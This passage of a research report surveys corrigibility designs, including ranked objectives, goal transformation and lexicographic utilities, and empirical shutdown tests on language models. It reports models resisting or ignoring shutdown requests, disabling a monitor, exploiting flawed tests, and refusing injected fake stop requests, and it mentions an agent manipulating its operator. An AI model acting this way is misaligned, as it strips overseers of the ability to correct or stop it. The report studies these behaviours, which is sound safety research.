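3. **Truthfulness.** It scores +1 if everything it tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. **Caution.** It loses utility if its move changes how well it could pursue a range of other aims, which discourages irreversible steps.
5. **The task.** This is the ordinary utility of the outcome, and it always lies between $-B$ and $B$.

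The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five, with weights $\alpha_1>\alpha_2>\dots>\alpha_5>0$. The weights have to be far enough apart that the lower functions can never outvote a higher one. An agent that acts or switches itself off instead of waiting loses $2\alpha_1$ on deference. By lying, taking an irreversible step and getting a better task outcome, it could gain at most $2\alpha_3+\alpha_4+2B\alpha_5$. Nayebi therefore requires that

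$$\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5.$$

In the worked example, $B$ is 20 and the weights are 1.2, 1, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.01. The agent would lose 2.4 by abandoning deference and gain at most 2.1, so it waits regardless of what it believes about its goal.

Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, this agent's best policy is always to wait for approval, leave the switch alone, tell the truth and avoid irreversible steps. This holds however often the human errs and whatever she can see, so it avoids the problem of the off-switch game, in which slight human fallibility can make the agent stop deferring. But the agent also asks when asking is wasteful. In the earlier example about deleting files, it would ask about every piece of code. If it can't describe the code to her, this yields an average of 1, compared with 1.75 for an assistant that sometimes goes ahead without asking.

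The proof assumes that the five functions measure what their names suggest. Nayebi shows that if a system has to learn them from data, the probability of a violation in a single decision is at most proportional to the errors in what it has learned and in its planning. For the human to benefit on average, conditions close to Carey and Everitt's vigilance and caution must also hold.

Nayebi extends the result to longer tasks and to agents that create other agents, provided that every new agent inherits the same five functions. But the theorem can apply only to agents that give the next step less than a tenth of the weight they give the present one. Let $\gamma$ be this relative weight. The theorem requires three safety margins to exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}=\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5$. One of these margins is always smaller than $\alpha_4$, and the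 required ordering of the weights $\alpha_i$ makes $B_{\max}$ larger than $4.5\alpha_4$. The condition can therefore hold only if $9\gamma/(1-\gamma)<1$, which means $\gamma<0.1$.

The theorem's upper limit on the probability of a violation also grows at least tenfold with each additional step. Over ten steps, it multiplies the errors by more than a billion, so the errors would have to be tiny for the limit to fall below 1. A ranked agent might still behave well on long tasks, but the theorem gives little reason to expect it to.

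People could also tamper with an agent after its designers have finished. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate these safety conditions. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

### Rewriting a goal so that it accepts updates

Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* takes almost any goal and changes how the agent earns reward for it, to make the agent accept goal updates sent through channels its designers have designated. Shutdown counts as one kind of update.

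The first step is surprising, because it gives the agent a free way to refuse updates. An agent that can refuse at no cost has no reason to spend effort on blocking the channel. The second step is to predict, for each action, how much reward the agent would collect in total under its original goal if it did refuse. The agent receives this predicted amount as soon as it chooses the action, whether it chooses to refuse or to accept, and it cares about nothing beyond this immediate reward. Finally, it gets a small bonus $\delta$ for choosing to accept. If $Q(s,a,\text{refuse})$ is the prediction for action $a$ in situation $s$, the new reward is

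$$R_C=Q(s,a,\text{refuse})+\delta\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{accept}].$$

Hudson tested this in a gridworld where the agent has to cross a square that sends a shutdown request with probability 0.9. A button elsewhere on the map disables the request. The agent earns 32 for reaching the target, discounted by 5 per cent per step, and a bonus of 8 for accepting the request. Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and the route via the button takes 14.

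| | Value under the original goal | Reward under the transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Direct route, accept | 1.9 | 27.2 |
| Detour to the button, refuse | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Detour to the button, accept | 15.6 | 23.6 |

Under the original goal, the agent takes the direct route and refuses to shut down. If its designers remove the option to refuse, it takes the detour and disables the request. Under the transformed goal, it does best by taking the direct route and accepting. The agent has no reason to provoke a request, because the bonus is for choosing to accept and doesn't depend on receiving one.

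In the experiment, Hudson trained 64 agents of each type. When the shutdown request was active, 89 per cent of the agents with the transformed goal shut down in one version of the map and 92 per cent in the other, about as many as received a request. In every other set-up, including two that rewarded shutdown directly, fewer than 10 per cent of agents shut down. Agents that had no option to refuse went to disable the request in 63 and 80 per cent of cases. When the request was switched off, all the agents with the transformed goal reached the target, so transforming the goal did not impair their ordinary work.

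In a second experiment, agents picked fruit, and certain unripe fruits triggered an update that would make the agents pick only ripe fruit. A large reward for accepting updates worked almost as well as the transformation, but agents that received this reward often ignored ripe fruit next to them and went after the fruits that triggered the update.

Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in the prompt. The models had programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests, and a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to do so. When the models knew how to disable the monitor, they did so in 73 per cent of cases without the transformed goal and in 1 per cent with it. With the transformed goal, they still tried to exploit the tests in 92 per cent of cases. The method should produce this result, since it leaves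 the original goal unchanged. Because the models were only prompted, we can't tell from this experiment whether training would make the behaviour last.

The method works only if blocking the channel in any other way would leave the agent at least slightly worse off, because the transformed goal gives it no reason to avoid blocking that has no downside. The predictions must also be good, and the agent must care only about its immediate reward. If training fails to instil that, the designers have built an agent with long-term aims and given it a working way to refuse their updates. To make the agent's successors corrigible as well, the designers would also need a list of the actions that create uncorrigible agents, and Hudson doesn't attempt a complete one. Even an agent that accepts every update can still do serious damage before anyone sends one.

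### After a warning, with nobody at the button

In the worked example, an agent successfully built to any of these designs shuts down or allows the shutdown if someone presses the button, whatever its posterior. The designs differ in how the agent behaves if nobody presses it.

| | What the agent does after the warning | What could lead it to shut itself down |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | stays on, stops running and looks again | its normal utility function, or a device it built earlier to press the button on bad news |
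| Same-length preferences | stops running, since idling is better at any length of life | nothing it would pay for |
| Ranked objectives | proposes an action and waits | nothing, because switching itself off scores as badly as acting without approval |
| Transformed goal | whatever the original goal favours, which here is to look again | any reason that the original goal gives it |

In every design except the ranked one, the agent still pauses because its estimate fell. An agent that had a faulty prior and missed the warning would still keep running until somebody noticed.

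The table also shows that the transformed agent can still act on the earlier reasons for preferring shutdown to idling, such as the risk that a fault might set it running again. An agent with same-length preferences can't, because those reasons all involve comparing a shorter life with a longer one. It might expect to do great harm if it stayed on and still have no preference for being off.

If running is the only thing the ranked agent can propose, it proposes running even though it expects this to be worth −8, and it runs if the human approves. In Nayebi's version for longer tasks, designers can include doing nothing among the actions the agent may propose, so it could ask for permission to idle. The human would decide better if she knew about the warning, but an agent that says nothing still gets the highest score for truthfulness, and its only reason to tell her comes from the task, which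 it ranks last.

Making shutdown independent of the agent's value estimates protects people when those estimates are wrong, but it also makes people responsible for noticing problems that the agent may have seen first. An agent that waits for a person's decision because it is uncertain what she wants has a stronger reason to report those problems, since it values her decision for what she knows.

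### Combining uncertainty with a fixed priority

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) try to keep both kinds of protection. Their agent is uncertain about people's preferences and learns them as in the off-switch game, but a shutdown instruction takes priority over everything it has learned.

They first recast the off-switch game as a signalling game, in which the human's choices are messages about her utility function. As in the original game, when the human isn't fully rational, the robot stays under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her preferences. A robot that keeps only a single best guess, as standard neural networks do, doesn't meet this condition.

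The second ingredient is incomplete preferences, this time on the human side. Developers commonly train language models by requiring people to choose which of two answers they prefer. Someone who can't compare the two may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that this makes her look less than fully rational to the robot. In the off-switch game, a robot that wrongly treats these reversals as mistakes has less reason to wait for her decision. They conclude that people need a way to say that two options are incomparable.

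The third ingredient makes the robot put the human's instruction about shutdown ahead of its task. Adding a bonus for obedience to the task's value would not guarantee this. With a bonus of 100, the robot disobeys if evading shutdown is worth 101 to the task, and any other finite bonus can be outweighed in the same way. This is because ordinary utilities are Archimedean, which means that enough of a small good always outweighs a large one. Benavoli and colleagues instead use lexicographic utilities, so the robot first compares its options by whether they follow the instruction and considers the task only to break ties. Nayebi gets a similar result with finite weights by assuming that the task's value has a known limit.

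Soares and colleagues had already warned that an agent that gives absolute priority to preserving its shutdown behaviour might use vast resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down if asked. Each check makes failure slightly less likely, and no amount of useful work can outweigh that reduction. Benavoli and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to learn from preference data that the value of shutting down depends on what the person has just said.

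Their agent's response to a warning depends on how it interprets an unpressed button. On their account, "shut down" means that she prefers the agent off, and "don't shut down" means that she prefers it on. If designers treat an unpressed button as an instruction to stay on, the agent can idle or ask her, but it can't shut itself down, even if it expects a fault to set it running again. If they treat it as no instruction at all, the agent's options tie at the top level and it chooses by its own estimate. It might then shut itself down for good reasons, or keep running because its prior is wrong.

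## What shutdown tests on trained AI systems show

Apart from a few training experiments, this report has so far covered theoretical agents whose beliefs and utilities an author specifies. No one specifies these for a language model, so researchers can only observe when it stops and try to work out why. If the theory applies, the model stops because new evidence makes running look worse than being off. But in most tests, a model that stops merely because someone told it to will look the same.

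### A shutdown during a maths test

In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) had thirteen models work through a list of maths problems, fetching each one by running a command. Partway through, each model received a warning that the next use of the command would trigger a script to shut it down. According to Thorstad's description of the study, a model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

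When the user's prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when the prompt added that the models should comply even if this interfered with the task. It fell to 2 per cent only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

Thorstad finds the initial rates unsurprising, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think shutdown would do more than interrupt it. Like the lightning strike in the off-switch game, the warning carries almost no information about whether the problems are worth solving. A Bayesian agent that valued the answers would resist too, and Benavoli and colleagues interpret the resistance as ordinary expected-utility maximisation. The theory gives an agent no reason to stop in this situation, so the high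 rates don't count against it.

The effect of the instructions is harder to interpret. "Shutdown has priority" could be evidence about what the user wants, which would lower the estimated value of carrying on. It could also be a rule that settles which of two conflicting orders to follow. Either way, resistance should fall. But Benavoli and colleagues point out that most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's prompt. This fits neither reading, because developers use the system prompt for instructions that should take precedence, so putting the instruction there should have made it both better evidence and a stronger rule.

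Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tried clearer instructions on three leading models. Thorstad reports that resistance disappeared when the researchers also explained that the models could let the shutdown happen by continuing to call the same command. The models also did not resist when told that the reason for the shutdown was that a more capable system would replace them.

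In principle, being told that something better will take over is evidence about value, because it makes being off worth more. But Rajamanoharan and Nanda added this reason to instructions that the models were already following every time, so it could not increase compliance. The result does count against a strong survival drive in this set-up, since such a drive should have made the models resist when told they would be replaced. To test whether models treat reasons as evidence, researchers would have to add reasons to the original, ambiguous instruction and compare one that bears on the value of the task with one that doesn't.

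### Interrupting agents at work

Thorstad also warns against drawing broad conclusions from one study of one task. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) adds variety by turning recorded agent sessions into shutdown tests. Each test cuts off a recording, inserts a shutdown request and records how a model responds. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first check a digital signature to see whether the request comes from its trusted operator.

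Biyani and colleagues tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections of programming work. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 are benchmarks, and SWE-chat contains developers' real conversations with coding agents. They interrupted each task at ten different points with six wordings of the request to stop, for a total of 63,000 tests. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model failed to follow. The last column comes from a separate test, in which they hid 32 fake requests in data that the model read during its work and counted stopping as a mistake.

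| Model | SWE-bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench | Terminal-Bench, no signature check | Fake requests that stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 6.1 | 11.7 | 47.5 | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 1.7 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 0 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 12 of 32 |
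| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 23.0 | 1 of 32 |

Most of the models nearly always stop when they can check the signature on a shutdown request. Without the check, most of them ignore far more requests. A Bayesian agent would do the same, because a request from an unknown source is weaker evidence of what its operator wants. But the runs without the check also left out the instructions that named a trusted operator, so the models lacked a clear rule as well as a reliable way to tell who sent the request.

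The models' use of the check fits the theory less well. On Terminal-Bench, 39 per cent of the non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious. Most of these came from Qwen, and few of them used the check, although under Good's theorem an agent has no reason to skip a free check. On SWE-chat, 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed the request was genuine. Some models' stated reason was to finish their work first. A separate model sorted the stated reasons into categories, and Biyani and colleagues caution that these don't establish why an agent actually carried on.

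The six wordings also provide a rough test of whether reasons matter. One message stated that the requesting team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the changes, which makes further work worthless. It produced the least non-compliance in all three collections. On SWE-chat, the rate was 0.3 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent for a bare request to stop. This would be expected if the models were weighing the value of continuing, but cancelling the task also removes the instruction that conflicts with stopping, which could also explain the result. In the runs without a signature check, the message with the least non-compliance stated that a human overseer had ordered an emergency halt, but gave no reason for it.

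Another message said that the agent had used 95 per cent of its token budget (its allowance of text) and told it to stop. Kimi took this as a reason to hurry and wrote that it needed to apply its fix before the budget ran out. It treated the message as evidence about how much time it had left, without changing the value it placed on the task.

A model that valued the finished work might be most reluctant to stop just before the end. On SWE-bench, non-compliance did rise from 0.3 per cent at the start of the recordings to 1.2 per cent at the end, where models more often claimed to be nearly done. On Terminal-Bench, it peaked in the middle, and on SWE-chat it hardly changed.

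These tests measure only how a model responds once a request arrives. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending one would get a perfect score. By contrast, Schlatter and colleagues gave their models the chance to disable the shutdown mechanism. The low rates in the table therefore don't show that newer models have stopped disabling it.

### Whether models stop when they are unsure

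Under the stopping rule, an agent needs to be more confident before it acts if a mistake would cost more. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this with exam questions. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one loses $\lambda$ and abstaining scores 0, so a model with confidence $c$ should answer only if

$$c\ge\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

The agent in the worked example gains 10 or loses 20, so $\lambda=2$ and the formula gives its break-even probability of 2/3. That probability rises to 91 per cent at $\lambda=10$ and 99 per cent at $\lambda=100$.

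Wang and colleagues stated the penalty in the prompt and varied it from 0.1 to 100, but the models barely changed how often they abstained. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-mini kept answering when the penalty was 10 or more, even though it reported an average confidence of 67 per cent. Its average score, scaled to the size of the penalty, was −0.54. Applying the formula to the model's stated confidence would have raised this to −0.09. Telling models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

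Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may differ from what drives its choices, but *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests that the two are related. Models answered a question, rated their confidence, and then chose whether to give the answer to a fictitious user or say that they didn't know. The ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right. The stopping rule requires an agent to abstain more often both when it is less sure and when mistakes have worse consequences. A model may do the first without the second, so the two findings are compatible.

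In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models simulated tools, such as bank accounts and door locks, and 144 requests that left out important details. When the prompt only mentioned that the model could quit, quit rates ranged from 0 to 34 per cent. A stricter prompt told the models that they must quit if, for example, they couldn't rule out bad consequences. Claude 4 Sonnet's quit rate then rose from 34 to 72 per cent, and GPT-5's from 1 to 12 per cent. Compared with a prompt that offered no option to quit, the stricter prompt raised safety scores by an average of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Just mentioning the option raised safety by 0.17.

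The scenarios were the same under both prompts, so the models had the same evidence of danger. An agent already weighing this evidence well should have needed less prompting. The models might have learned from the stricter prompt how much their users valued caution, but it was also an order to quit.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to varying the evidence. It uses 263 pairs of tasks that differ in a single detail of the request, the tools or the environment. In one version the agent should act, and in the other it should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent scores only if it gets both versions right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 per cent of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4 per cent.

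In the most relevant group of tasks, the agent discovers a risk only after it has started work. When a model handled the harmless version of a task correctly, it held back in the risky version from 49 per cent of the time (MiniMax M2.5) to 92 per cent (Claude Sonnet 4.6), depending on the model. This is the best evidence here that some models stop because of what they find, since they carried on when the risk was absent.

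The models did much worse at checking before acting. When a user asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, some agents cancelled first and only then found that no suitable seat existed. Checking first would have taken almost no effort, and the agents couldn't undo the cancellation. The models also didn't hold back more reliably when a task involved changing something than when it only asked for a report. They got the second version right in 58.5 per cent of cases for tasks that involved a change and 61.8 per cent for tasks that asked for a report.

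### Training a model to ask

A model can also learn from rewards when to ask the overseer. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to a series of decisions. At each step, the agent either acts or asks, and the overseer simultaneously either trusts it or steps in. The overseer can change the outcome only if the agent asks. Both receive the same reward, which falls when the agent does something unsafe, and by a much smaller amount whenever the agent asks or the overseer steps in.

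In a gridworld with patches of lava, an unsafe move loses 50 points, while asking the overseer loses 0.1 and so does the overseer stepping in. Asking is therefore worthwhile when the chance of an unsafe move exceeds 0.4 per cent, ignoring effects on later moves. The overseer doesn't know where the agent is going and can only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. The agent still learned to ask near lava, and unsafe moves fell from about 15 per cent to zero. An agent can therefore have reason to defer to an overseer who knows less about the task, provided that the overseer recognises the danger.

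Overman and Bayati then trained two copies of a language model, one as agent and one as overseer, on scenarios adapted from the collection that Bonagiri and colleagues used. The trained agent asked 99.4 per cent of the time at risky points and 3.9 per cent at safe ones. No real person took part, and the designers had marked in advance which points were risky. Overman and Bayati state that their method doesn't rely on uncertainty about people's preferences. The training rewarded the agent for recognising risky situations, so it could learn when to ask without estimating whether its goal was right.

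### An experiment that would test the theory

None of these studies shows that a language model holds a posterior over utilities or acts on one. Schlatter and colleagues varied the instruction, as did Bonagiri and colleagues. Wang and colleagues varied the stakes. Liu and colleagues varied the facts, but they sometimes did so by changing the request itself, and they didn't vary how strongly the facts pointed to harm.

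A more direct test would keep the instruction fixed and vary the evidence that the task is harmful. For example, an agent might have the task of deleting old customer records, with permission to stop at any time. As it works, it would find messages that suggest, more or less strongly, that the company still needs the records. The agent in the worked example starts at odds of 4 to 1 that its goal is right. It would respond as follows to a single warning:

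| How much likelier the warning is if the goal is wrong | Loss if the goal is wrong | Earlier evidence | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 20 | none | continues |
| 6 times | 20 | none | stops |
| 1.5 times | 30 | none | stops |
| 6 times | 20 | two reassuring reports | continues |

The last row would be especially informative because a model that had only learned to stop when it read alarming words would stop after the same warning whether or not reassuring reports had come first. Researchers don't know a real model's starting odds or utilities, so they could test only whether its stopping rate shifts in the predicted directions. They would also need control messages that sound just as alarming but have no bearing on the task. Biyani and colleagues' method could supply realistic settings if researchers inserted the new evidence into a recorded session in place of a shutdown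 request.

If the model shifted in all these ways, it would behave as if it had a posterior, whatever its internal workings. The researchers could then let it choose between pausing, asking and shutting down permanently. An agent that has only lost confidence in its goal should pause or ask. It should choose permanent shutdown more often only if it also has other evidence, such as evidence that staying on would be very harmful.
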